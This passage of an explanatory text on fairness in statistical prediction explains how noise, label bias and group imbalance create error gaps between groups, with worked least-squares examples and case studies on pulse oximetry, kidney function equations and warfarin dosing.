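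False alarms, however, were less common for darker skin. An upward offset produces this pattern because it makes false alarms less common and missed cases more common, whereas extra noise alone would usually increase both. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, cites an earlier American study of patients whose oximeters read between 92 and 96 per cent. True saturation was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of the Black patients and 3.6 per cent of the White patients.

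Occult hypoxaemia is the dangerous combination of low blood oxygen and a reassuring pulse oximeter reading. A reading can be too high because of a consistent error, random noise or both, so Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, modelled the risk of occult hypoxaemia from both the average error and the spread of errors in Black and White patients.

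The measurement error is also partly one of scale, meaning that its size changes with the patient's oxygen saturation. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes experiments on live pigs in which pigmentation made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. This fits clinical findings that the overestimate for patients with darker skin grows as their saturation falls. Subtracting a constant from the reading would then correct it at one level of saturation and leave errors at others.

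A hospital model that predicts deterioration from oximeter readings could include a group term with a separate slope, but this would require a good measure of skin tone and would not help people who read the device at home. Repairing the oximeter would help in both settings. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a prototype that used lasers instead of light-emitting diodes showed almost no difference between darker and lighter skin. The prototype was not approved for clinical use.

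Regulators are moving towards testing each group separately. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends that manufacturers test new oximeters on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The largest difference in average error between groups should be below 1.5 percentage points when true saturation is above 85 per cent, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85 per cent. The draft also keeps a limit on overall error.

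Meeting the proposed limits might not be enough. The average differences in the English study were no larger than about 1.5 points, yet some oximeter models missed far more cases of low oxygen in patients with darker skin. The comparison is rough because the FDA proposes testing healthy volunteers in a laboratory, whereas the English patients were critically ill.

MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that the FDA also wants manufacturers to evaluate oximeters it has already cleared for sale. The guidance is still a draft, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year.

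### The same noise for everyone

Groups can have unequal errors because one group's measurements are noisier. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that noise can also cause unequal errors when it is the same for everyone, even if the outcomes are correct, the features and outcome are related in the same way in both groups, and the data are unlimited.

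In the paper's example, the outcome equals the true input, so a perfect measurement would predict the outcome exactly. The true input averages 1 in a green group and 4 in an orange group, with variances of 0.5 and 1. Everyone's measurement has added noise of variance 1. The green group makes up two thirds of the population. One sentence in the paper reverses the proportions, but the paper's figures require a green majority.

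The calculation takes three steps.

1. The true input has an overall mean of 2 and an overall variance of 8/3, of which 2/3 comes from differences within the groups and 2 from the difference between their averages.
2. The readings have variance 8/3 + 1 = 11/3. The pooled slope is the true variance divided by this, which is 8/11, and the intercept is 6/11.
3. The average prediction is 14/11 for the green group and 38/11 for the orange group. The mean residuals are therefore −3/11 and +6/11.

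Noise flattens the line, which pulls every prediction towards the overall average. The overall average is closer to the majority's average than to the minority's, so the minority's predictions are further off. Here the orange group's mean residual is twice the size of the green group's, as the balance rule requires when orange makes up one third of the data and green two thirds. The mean squared errors are 0.64 for green and 0.90 for orange.

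Khani and Liang derive a general formula for these gaps. With one input, let λ be the fraction of the variance in the readings that is due to noise, β the true slope, and Δ the difference between the groups' average true inputs. The mean residuals differ by λβΔ, and the group errors differ by

error in B − error in A = (λβ)² × [V_B − V_A + (2p − 1)Δ²],

where V_A and V_B are the variances of the true input in each group and p is A's share. The last term contains the group share. It is zero when the groups are equal in size and grows as A comes to dominate, provided the groups' averages differ. In the example, λ is 3/11 and the formula gives a gap of 0.26.

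Measurement noise could explain part of the SAT results. A test score is a noisy measure of how well prepared a student is, so a single regression line should overpredict the grades of any group whose average score is low. Marini and colleagues found overprediction for Black students, whose average scores are below the overall mean. The direction of the error fits this explanation, but other differences between students could have the same effect.

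Adding a separate intercept for each group removes the gap in mean residuals. In the example, it also lowers the errors to 0.34 for green and 0.52 for orange. But the shared slope falls to 0.4, and the model relies heavily on group averages. An orange person now gets a prediction 1.8 higher than a green person with the same reading and the same true input. Using group averages makes the predictions more accurate on average, because they add information when readings are noisy. It also gives two equally able applicants different predictions because they belong to different groups, which many people would consider unfair and some laws may forbid.

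Including a group term has a second drawback if the groups' true averages later become equal. The model keeps part of the old difference until enough new data outweigh the old, whereas a model without group membership immediately has no gap in mean residuals.

Correcting the slope for noise still involves a trade-off, because it makes the two groups' errors equal but larger than under the pooled fit. Dividing the pooled slope by 8/11 recovers the true line, which has a mean residual of zero and an error of 1.00 in each group. Repeated readings would reduce the error in both groups, and Khani and Liang recommend them for estimating the noise.

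To see whether the pattern holds outside the theory, they took three real data sets, put every input on a common scale, and added the same amount of noise to each input. They then fitted least squares and averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test rows. The table shows how the gaps changed as the noise increased.

| Data set and groups | Rows | First group's share | Gap in squared error | Gap in mean residuals, without a group term |
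|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in US communities, by race | 1,994 | 50% | Grew | Grew |
| Law students' final grades, by race | 20,798 | 86% | Grew only without a group term | Grew |
| Law students' final grades, by sex | 20,798 | 56% | Did not grow | Did not grow |
| Secondary students' final grades, by sex | 649 | 59% | Did not grow | Grew |

The law-school data match the formula closely. Dividing the students by race gives groups with different averages and very unequal sizes, and noise hurts the minority more. Noise has no such effect when the same students are divided by sex, which gives groups with similar averages and sizes.

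These experiments show that added noise can widen a gap in real data, but not how much of the original gap came from noise, because nobody knows how noisy the inputs already were.

### Four tests for six causes

The table applies four tests to the cases worked through above. Each entry is B's mean squared error, measured against recorded outcomes in the first column of numbers and independently checked outcomes in the others. B makes up 10 per cent of the data in the first five rows and one third in the last row, which is Khani and Liang's example with the orange group as B.

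| Cause | Pooled fit, recorded outcomes | Pooled fit, checked outcomes | After adding rows from B until shares are equal | With group terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's true slope is different | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| B's recorded outcomes are 1 too low | 1.81 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| B's input reads 1 too high | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| B's input has extra noise | 4.34 | 4.34 | 3.22 | 3.00 |
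| B's true outcomes vary more | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Everyone's input is equally noisy, and B's average is higher | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Label bias is the only cause for which adding rows or group terms raises B's error, and the increase shows up only when error is measured against checked outcomes. Measured against recorded outcomes, B's error would fall from 1.81 to 1.25 with equal shares and to 1.00 with group terms, the same values as in the table row above the one for label bias.

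Refitting with group terms or a more flexible model, as in the earlier audit, can identify some causes from recorded data alone. It cannot separate three pairs of explanations:

- Outcomes that really are lower in B look the same as outcomes that someone recorded too low. Separating them takes checked outcomes for a sample of people.
- An input that reads 1 too high in B looks the same as a correct input and a true line that is 2 lower. Separating them takes a comparison with a trusted instrument.
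- Extra noise in B's input looks the same as a shallower true slope with noisier outcomes. If inputs and noise are normally distributed, the match is exact. Separating them takes repeated readings of the same people.

Several causes can be present at once. A hospital might record too few diagnoses for minority patients, measure their oxygen levels inaccurately and fit one model to everybody. Checking the recorded outcomes should then come first, because a group term improves B's predictions under most of the other causes but would build any error in the labels into those predictions.

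## How much imbalance matters in real data

In the synthetic cases, a dominant group produces a large gap in error because the analyst gives the two groups different relations between inputs and outcome. Real groups may differ much less, and experiments that change a group's share of real training data often find a small effect. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broader tests, on seven data sets that fairness researchers often use, in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*.

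### Removing a group from the training data

Ceccon and colleagues removed 0, 20, 80 or 100 per cent of a historically disadvantaged group from each training set. They left the test sets unchanged, so they could measure errors even for a group missing from training. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) also varies the training data but keeps the test set fixed, with balanced groups. It notes that such a test set isolates the effect of the training data but does not predict performance in the real population.

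Every outcome is yes or no, and yes benefits the person, as with a good credit rating or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. The main measure is the gap in true positive rates, which is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. A group's true positive rate is the fraction of its actual positives that the model identifies. No model had group membership as an input. The table gives averages over ten runs. The models are logistic regressions in the first six rows and neural networks for the two sets of medical images.

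| Data set and disadvantaged group | Group's share | How well inputs reveal the group | Gap, nobody removed | Gap, 80% removed | Gap, all removed | Gap, all positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income), women | 32% | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult (high income), unmarried people | 52% | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Compas (no reoffending), African Americans | 40% | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
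| Crime (low local crime rate), non-White communities | 42% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Folktables (employment), non-White people | 11% | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German (good credit), people of 25 or under | 19% | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 46% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), people with dark skin | 14% | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

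The third column shows how well a separate model predicts group membership from the inputs. It is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group and a random member of the other in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Removing 80 per cent of the group never changed the gap by more than 0.03. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in only two cases, women in Adult and women in NIH. In Adult, the census records that Chen and colleagues used, the logistic regression identified 53 per cent of high-earning women when the training set included all the women or a fifth of them, and 41 per cent when it included none. The drop was larger for a random forest, from 54 to 34 per cent.

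Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasises underrepresentation in training data. Since reliable data on disadvantaged groups are scarce, they recommend using these data to test models before using them for training. They also warn against treating the result as a general excuse for neglecting inclusion.

### Whether this contradicts the theory

These results are consistent with the least-squares derivation above, where a group's share has no effect if all groups follow the same relation and the model can express it. In Folktables, a model trained without any non-White people still identified 78 per cent of those who were employed, compared with 79 per cent when non-White people were included. The relation between the inputs and employment seems to hold for everyone else as well as for White people, at least near the point where the classifier switches from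 no to yes.

But Folktables is a weak test, because the original sample was 89 per cent White. If the groups need different predictions but the model can supply only one constant, the minority's excess error is proportional to the square of the majority's share. At 89 per cent, that error is already 79 per cent of what it would be if the minority were missing altogether, so removing the rest of the minority can't add much more. Removing more people from an unbalanced data set is therefore a poor way to measure the harm from the original imbalance.

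The data sets that start close to balance are more informative. By the same formula, complete removal should multiply the disadvantaged group's excess error by 2.8 in Compas, 3.0 in Crime and 3.4 in NIH. The gap stayed flat in Compas and grew by only 0.05 in NIH, which suggests that the groups' relations are similar in those two data sets. The Crime result is weak evidence because the gap varied so much between runs that a change of less than about 0.11 would not have been significant. The same threshold for German is about 0.10.

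In Adult, women's excess error grew by 0.01 when 80 per cent of the women were removed and by another 0.12 when the rest were removed. This doesn't match a pooled compromise, in which a single constant serves both sexes and about 70 per cent of the increase would have come from the first step. A likelier explanation is that some inputs act as group terms. Adult records whether a person is a husband or a wife, for example, and a fifth of the women is still well over a thousand people, enough to estimate a few coefficients. With no women, the data contain almost no information about the coefficient for wives.

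*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) proposes a related explanation for neural networks. It varies a group's share of the data from 0 to 100 per cent in eleven steps, keeping the total number of rows fixed, and argues that share matters more when the network's internal representation separates the groups. The results from Ceccon and colleagues fit this idea fairly well. Removing a group completely changed the gap by at least 0.05 in the four comparisons where the group is easiest to infer from the inputs, and by no more than 0.02 in the other four. In two of those four, though, the gap narrowed. How easily a model can separate the groups may therefore predict whether removing one matters, but not which group is left worse off.

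### What a gap in true positive rates leaves out

The narrower gaps may not mean that predictions improved overall for the people who were removed. Leaving every unmarried person out of the Adult training data raised the share of high-earning unmarried people that the random forest identified from 35 to 51 per cent. This is probably because about 45 per cent of married people in the data earn more than $50,000, compared with 7 per cent of unmarried people, so a model trained only on married people predicts high incomes too often. It then identifies more of the unmarried high earners, but also wrongly labels more lower earners as high earners.

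The true positive rate measures only the first of these effects. Because 93 per cent of unmarried people are not high earners, a rise of just over 1 percentage point in their false alarm rate would add as many errors as the 16-point improvement removes. If least squares were fitted to the same outcomes coded as 0 and 1, the problem would appear as a negative mean residual for unmarried people.

The study's true positive rates cannot be used to estimate how much squared error a dominant group causes. A classifier's true positive rate changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off, while squared error changes whenever a prediction changes. Estimating the effect would require refitting the model with group terms, as in the earlier audit, and scoring it on squared error.

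### Flipped labels in the same data

Wrong labels had a much larger effect. Ceccon and colleagues changed positive labels to negative for part or all of the disadvantaged group. Flipping every positive label raised the gap to 0.55 for women in Adult and 0.48 for women in NIH. Even flipping 20 per cent of the labels raised it to 0.21 in Adult and 0.09 in NIH, more than removing 80 per cent of the people did. A model that can recognise the group learns the false pattern from wrong labels, whereas missing rows only leave it with the majority's pattern.

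Flipping all the labels in Compas narrowed the gap slightly, an apparent exception, but it also made the model nearly useless for both groups. The true positive rate fell from 0.85 to 0.22 for White defendants and from 0.68 to 0.07 for African Americans. The Compas inputs reveal little about race, so the wrong labels lowered predictions for everyone. Gaps can be misleading in other ways too. In the simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu and Hernandez, 2026), about three quarters of an apparent improvement came from an increase in one group's missed cases.

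Ceccon and colleagues also argue that when 20 per cent of a group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out may be better than including it. The evidence is mixed. For women in Adult, the two choices gave practically the same gap. For unmarried people, leaving them out narrowed the gap by 0.13, but it also narrowed the gap by 0.07 when all the labels were correct, for the reason given above. The safer conclusion is that mislabelled rows can cancel the benefit of including a group.

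### A kidney equation without its group term

Researchers have used least squares to fit an equation for kidney function to the same people with and without a term for race. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard American equation from 2009 uses creatinine, age, sex and race. It gives Black patients estimates 15.9 per cent higher than those for other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, because the Black participants in the data used to develop it had higher measured GFR at the same creatinine level.

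Many doctors objected that race is a social category and does not belong in such an equation. In 2021 the equation's developers refitted it without race, using the same 8,254 people, of whom 2,601 (31.5 per cent) were Black. The refit is strictly a pooled fit, and we can use the theory to predict roughly how it should behave.

The developers fitted the logarithm of GFR, so a difference of 15.9 per cent becomes a constant difference of 0.148, much as in Case 2. The pooled line should lie 68.5 per cent of the way from Black patients' level to everyone else's, so its estimates would be about 10 per cent too low for Black patients and 5 per cent too high for others. These figures are approximate because the refit also changed the coefficients on creatinine and age, which can account for part of the difference.

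The developers then tested several equations on 4,050 other people. The table gives the median of measured minus estimated GFR, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. A positive value means the estimate is too low.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | −3.7 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| Creatinine, race multiplier dropped and nothing refitted | +7.1 | −0.5 | +7.6 |
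| Creatinine, refitted without race | +3.6 | −3.9 | +7.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | −2.5 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | +0.1 | −2.9 | +3.0 |

The refitted creatinine equation errs in opposite directions for the two groups, as expected, but the errors in the table are almost equal in size, which looks wrong. By the balance rule, the Black residual in the development data should be about 2.2 times as large as the other group's. The ratio would have been six if the developers had fitted the equation to the test sample, which was only 14.3 per cent Black.

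The departure comes from the new sample. The equation with race had no bias in either group in the development data, but in the test sample it overestimated GFR by 3.7 for Black participants and by 0.5 for others. Part of that shift reflects different ways of measuring GFR. Subtracting these errors from those of the equation without race isolates the effect of removing race, which lowered estimates by 7.3 for Black participants and raised them by 3.4 for others. The ratio of these changes is 2.1, close to the 2.2 implied by the development shares.

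Some of that agreement is luck. The balance rule applies to means on the logarithmic scale, but these figures are medians on the ordinary scale, and the one for Black participants is uncertain by nearly 2 units. For the equations that include cystatin C, a second blood marker, the same subtraction gives +2.6 and −2.3. These have a ratio of 1.1 in magnitude, while the group shares in that development sample imply 1.5.

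The developers also varied the weight of Black participants in the fit from 0 to 100 per cent. This changed the error in each group but not the difference between the groups, as in Case 2. Dropping the race multiplier without refitting puts the whole difference on Black patients, while refitting splits it between the two groups.

Adding cystatin C reduced the difference itself, from 7.6 to 3.0. Cystatin C depends much less on race than creatinine does, so the two groups need more similar equations when both markers are available. A review of validation studies, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that equations using both markers overestimated filtration rate by an average of 1.8 in both groups. But the range of uncertainty for Black patients was wide, from an overestimate of 6.1 to an underestimate of 2.6.

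The refit had a modest effect on accuracy. With race in the creatinine equation, 85.1 per cent of estimates for Black participants and 89.5 per cent for others were within 30 per cent of the measured value. After the refit without race, the figures were 87.2 and 86.5 per cent. Accuracy rose for Black participants, the minority, because the old equation's estimates were too high for them in this sample and the refit lowered them.

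Small errors still matter when a diagnosis depends on a cut-off. The developers estimated that switching to the refitted equation would raise the share of Black American adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 14.3 to 16.3 per cent. The share of other adults would fall from 11.7 to 10.3 per cent, which is about 3.2 million fewer people.

Whether the compromise is worthwhile also depends on where doctors use the equation. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without the values for Black patients, citing the smaller share of Black people in European countries. Where there are very few Black patients, the refitted equation would introduce an overestimate for almost all patients to reduce the error for that small group, but the European choice gives the Black patients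 the largest error in the table.

### Warfarin doses

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. Too much can cause serious bleeding and too little can allow clots. Dosing formulas predict the stable weekly dose from age, body size, other medicines and genetic variants, mainly in the genes VKORC1 and CYP2C9.

*Strategies for Equitable Pharmacogenomic-Guided Warfarin Dosing Among European and African American Individuals* (Wiley, VanHouten and colleagues, 2017) compared pooled and separate regressions for 1,928 White patients and 253 Black patients (11.6 per cent of the sample) at one American hospital. The table shows the average absolute error in milligrams per week.

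| Inputs | White, pooled fit | Black, pooled fit | Black, separate fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, body size, smoking and other medicines | 11.7 | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| The same, plus 3 common variants | 8.8 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| The same, plus 19 variants | 8.6 | 12.2 | 11.9 |

With three variants, the pooled formula's error is 4.1 mg larger for Black patients. A separate regression for Black patients removes only 0.2 mg of that gap, so the majority's dominance of the fit appears to explain little of it. Even the 0.2 mg may overstate the improvement, because Wiley and colleagues had no outside sample and the patients used for testing overlapped with those used for fitting. This favours a regression with many coefficients and only 253 patients. They regard an improvement as clinically important only if it is at least 0.5 to 1 mg a day, or 3.5 to 7 mg a week.

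Most of the gap has causes other than imbalance. Black patients' doses are higher and vary more, so giving everybody 35 mg a week produces an error of 16.1 mg for Black patients and 13.2 mg for White patients. The choice of inputs widens the gap. Adding the three genetic variants lowers the error by 2.9 mg for White patients but only 1.1 mg for Black patients, because the variants are much rarer among Black patients. The CYP2C9 variant \*2, for example, accounts for 14.9 per cent of copies of the gene in White patients and 2.4 per cent in Black patients. Another variant, \*8, which is not among the three, accounts for 7.3 per cent of copies in Black patients and is almost absent in White patients.

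The majority can therefore influence a formula before anyone fits it, by affecting which predictors researchers look for. Leaving out predictors that matter for the minority raises its noise floor, and neither extra rows nor group terms would lower it. Drozda, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Poor warfarin dose prediction with pharmacogenetic algorithms*, found that adding variants important in African Americans improved dose predictions for them. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* counted 191 studies that had developed genetic dosing formulas by May 2020. Only 46 of them had at least 5 per cent Black participants.

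### Do the groups need different warfarin formulas?

Researchers disagree about whether the genetic effects themselves differ by race. Limdi, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Race influences warfarin dose changes associated with genetic factors*, studied 1,357 patients, 44 per cent of them African American. VKORC1 variants were associated with a 28.9 per cent lower dose in European Americans and a 19.9 per cent lower dose in African Americans. For CYP2C9\*2, the reductions were 20.6 and 3.0 per cent. Fitting a separate regression for each group predicted doses better in both, and they recommend separate formulas rather than one formula with a race term.

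An earlier paper from the same lead author, *Warfarin pharmacogenetics*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about VKORC1. The gene explained more of the variation in dose among White patients than among Black or Asian patients, but mostly because the variant was more common among White patients. The same genotype predicted similar doses in every group.

Limdi and colleagues found that each copy of the VKORC1 variant lowers the dose by 28.9 per cent in White patients and 19.9 per cent in Black patients. Even if the coefficients differ that much, a rough calculation shows why separate formulas helped Wiley and colleagues' patients so little.

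1. From the variant's frequency in each group, the variance of the number of copies is about 0.47 in White patients and 0.19 in Black patients. Black patients therefore have about 5 per cent of the weight in the pooled slope, less than half their share of the sample.
2. The pooled slope is then almost exactly the White one. On a logarithmic scale it is wrong by about 0.11 for Black patients.
3. Most Black patients have no copies of the variant, so the wrong slope shifts their predictions by only about 5 per cent in a typical case, or 2 mg a week.
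4. The typical error of the pooled formula for Black patients is about 17 mg a week. A misfit of 2 mg adds between 1 and 2 per cent to their mean squared error.

The Black patients who do carry the variant are less fortunate, since each copy makes their predicted dose about a tenth too low.

Pooling could do more harm where the groups' levels are further apart. *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* sorted patients in a large international data set into classes by genotype. In the class with normal sensitivity to warfarin, the median dose was 40 mg a week for Black patients, 36 mg for White patients and 28 mg for Asian patients. If a formula had no group term and matched the White patients' median, it would give Asian patients in this class about 8 mg a week too much, or 29 per cent of their median dose. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing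 Algorithms* counts a difference of more than 20 per cent as potentially important for treatment.

### Facts that predict whether imbalance will matter

The kidney and warfarin formulas have similar gaps in their history of use, but pooling matters much more for the kidney formula. Removing race from this creatinine equation increases Black patients' mean squared error on the logarithmic scale by roughly a quarter, if the noise is about the same in the test sample as in the development data. The difference in VKORC1 slopes adds less than 2 per cent to Black patients' error in predicted warfarin dose. Once the labels are known to be sound, an analyst can make the same comparison in a new data set using the following facts.

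- How far apart are the groups' own predictions for the same inputs, compared with the noise? If group terms barely lower the minority's held-out error, changing its share of the rows will barely help either.
- Does the difference lie in the level or in a slope? A difference in level affects every member of the minority. A difference in slope matters mainly for members far from the average input, so its effect on the group's error depends on how many of them there are.
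- Do other inputs already carry the difference? Cystatin C more than halved the gap between the kidney equations' errors. In Adult, inputs that reveal sex seem to have protected women until the training data contained none.
- What is the minority's share now? If the groups differ only by a constant, doubling a 10 per cent minority's share removes only about a fifth of its excess error.
- Did researchers choose the inputs by studying the majority? If so, the minority may have a high noise floor, and better predictors will help it more than extra rows.
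- Does a decision depend on a cut-off? A modest mean residual can change many decisions if large numbers of people are close to it, as with the diagnosis of kidney disease.

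## Whether larger models and longer training remove the gap

Most of the gaps derived so far come from rigid models, such as a constant or a single line. A neural network or a large set of decision trees can fit far more complicated relations. Whether a big enough model can fit both groups well depends mainly on how well the inputs indicate who belongs to which group.

### What a flexible model can work out from the inputs

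Suppose a model can take any form and has unlimited training data, but no input for group membership. For people with inputs x, squared error is lowest when the model predicts their average outcome, which is

P(A | x) × m_A(x) + P(B | x) × m_B(x).

Here P(A | x) is the fraction of people with inputs x who belong to the majority, A, and m_A(x) and m_B(x) are the two groups' average outcomes at x. The minority's excess error at x is then

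P(A | x)² × (m_A(x) − m_B(x))².

This is the formula for a single constant, with the group share p replaced by P(A | x). If the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, P(A | x) equals p everywhere and a more flexible model does not help. In the running example, with slopes of 2 in A and 1 in B and shares of 90 and 10 per cent, the best model of any form is the straight line with slope 1.9. A network with a billion parameters could at best reproduce that line, and B's excess error would still be 0.81.

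The model now gets a second input, z, that predicts each person's group with equal accuracy in both groups. It could be a crude stand-in for a postcode.

| How often z is right | Excess error in A | Excess error in B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

These values are for a model whose slope on x depends on z. Adding z to a linear regression as an ordinary input would leave B's excess error at 0.81, because the average outcome is zero at both values of z. A flexible model can learn the interaction without anyone specifying it, which is the best reason to expect larger models to help.

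The guess has to be accurate, though. When z is right 90 per cent of the time, half of the people it assigns to B belong to A, because A is so much larger. The model gives everyone assigned to B a slope of 1.5, so A's error rises slightly.

An analyst who knows each person's group can estimate this limit in real data by fitting one model for P(A | x) and a regression with group terms for m_A and m_B. Averaging the second formula over B's members then gives the lowest excess error that a model trained on overall squared error could reach without a group term. If the current model's excess error is already close to that value, a larger model won't help much.

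### More parameters when the inputs are identical

Maity and colleagues studied the unfavourable case, in which both groups have the same inputs but different coefficients. They began with plain linear regression. With ample data, the minority's excess error tends to p² times the squared difference between the groups' coefficients, which is 0.81 in the running example. With fewer rows the share still matters in much the same way. If γ is the number of coefficients divided by the number of rows, and is below 1, the difference D between the groups' coefficients adds

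D² × [pγ + p²(1 − 2γ)] / (1 − γ)

to the minority's error. With p at 0.9 and D at 1, this is 0.82 when there are ten rows per coefficient and 0.90 when there are two. Noise in the training outcomes adds a further amount that is the same for both groups. With a noise variance of 1, that amount is 0.11 at ten rows per coefficient and 1.00 at two.

When there are more coefficients than rows, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Maity and colleagues use the one with the smallest sum of squares. If the signal is strong compared with the noise, adding coefficients can raise the minority's error. Suppose the squared coefficients add up to ten times the noise variance and are the same in both groups. The minority's error above the noise floor is then 5.3 times the noise variance with 1.5 coefficients per row, 6.0 times with two and 7.8 times with four.

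The majority's error rises by the same amount, so this increase is not really specific to minorities. In plain linear regression, adding a parameter means adding an input, so the same total signal is spread over more inputs while the number of rows stays fixed. Maity and colleagues thought this described modern networks poorly, since those usually improve with size.

They therefore turned to the random transformations described earlier, where the number of parameters can grow while the inputs stay the same. Once there are more parameters than rows, the minority's error falls or stays level as the model grows. Their theorem gives the exact limiting error for a model of any relative size. The claim that the error never rises has weaker support, because it comes from plotting that formula for only some group shares and coefficients.

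Even when the minority group's error falls, the drop may be small. With identical inputs and ample data, that error still approaches p² times the squared difference between the groups' coefficients, whatever the model's size. Maity and colleagues warn practitioners not to treat a larger model as a way to help a minority group.

The results for classification are less reassuring. Larger models always reduced the majority's error, but their effect on the minority depended on the angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors. Larger models helped the minority when the angle was below 90 degrees, which means that the groups broadly agree on which inputs make a positive outcome more likely, and harmed it when the angle was above 90 degrees.

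Classification results can also fail to show a gap that matters in regression. In the running example, the best prediction in both groups is that an outcome is above zero whenever x is above zero. A classifier built from the pooled line therefore makes the best possible yes-or-no predictions for B, even though the line's squared error in B is 81 per cent higher than necessary. Almost all the experiments on model size and training time test classification.

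### Gaps that more parameters do not close

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2025), Subramonian, Bell and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They analyse ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Their model first forms random linear combinations of the inputs, and the number of combinations represents the size of a network. The groups may differ in their coefficients, in their noise and in how much their inputs vary.

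In one experiment, 90 per cent of the rows came from a majority group and 10 per cent from a minority. The true coefficients and the noise were the same for both groups, but some inputs varied in the minority and were zero for everyone in the majority. As the number of parameters grew, the minority's error sometimes levelled off above the majority's, and making the model still larger did not close the gap.

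The gap comes from a shortage of minority data. Each simulated data set has 400 rows, so about 40 belong to the minority. If 100 of 200 inputs vary only within the minority, those 40 rows alone have to determine 100 coefficients, because the majority rows contain no information about them. Collecting more minority rows could supply the missing information, but adding parameters to the model cannot.

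The two theories therefore describe different problems.

| | Maity and colleagues | Subramonian and colleagues, minority experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same distribution in both groups | Some inputs vary only in the minority |
| True coefficients | Different | The same |
| What the extra parameters add | Nonlinear functions of the inputs | Linear combinations of the inputs |
| Main source of the minority's disadvantage | One model for two relations | Too few minority rows |
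| Result as the model grows | The minority's error falls or stays level | A gap between the groups can remain |

The results in the last row are compatible because the minority's error can fall while a gap remains. Neither theory covers the case where flexibility should help most, when the groups need different predictions and a nonlinear model could distinguish the groups.

In another of Subramonian and colleagues' experiments, the groups have different coefficients, and every input has variance 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other. With 300 inputs, the average of a person's squared inputs would identify their group almost perfectly. But a model built from linear combinations of the inputs is still linear, however many combinations it uses, so it cannot use this average to tell the groups apart.

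That experiment used groups of equal size, and the effect of model size depended on how the number of inputs compared with the number of rows. With more inputs than rows, the gap under one joint model rose as parameters were added, peaked when the number of parameters equalled the number of rows, and then fell. At the peak, the model is just large enough to fit every training row exactly, which makes it very sensitive to noise. With fewer inputs than rows, the gap usually fell and levelled off above zero. With nearly equal numbers of inputs and rows, the gap rose with model size and stayed high.

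Subramonian and colleagues call bias amplified when the gap in error between groups is larger under one joint model than under two models fitted separately. They measure amplification by dividing the first gap by the second, which can be misleading when the second is close to zero. For one case they derive an approximate ratio of c / |c − 1|, where c is one group's noise variance divided by the other's. This ratio is infinite when the two variances are equal, however small the joint model's gap. An analyst should look at the group errors themselves before treating a high ratio as a problem.

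Joint training can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, after flipping 5 per cent of the training labels for red digits and 25 per cent for green. Models trained separately on each colour differed greatly in error, but a model trained on both had about the same error for each. The rule for reading a digit is the same in either colour, so the more accurately labelled red examples improved predictions for green ones.

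### Regularisation and early stopping

*Regularisation* discourages a model from fitting the training data too closely, for example with ridge regression's penalty. The penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, not towards either group's coefficients, so its effect on a minority depends on where the minority's coefficients lie relative to zero. The table shows the effect of a penalty of λ times the squared slope on the running example and on the same example with the slopes swapped.

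| Penalty λ | Slopes 2 in A, 1 in B: fitted slope | Excess error in A | Excess error in B | Slopes 1 in A, 2 in B: fitted slope | Excess error in A | Excess error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 1.60 |

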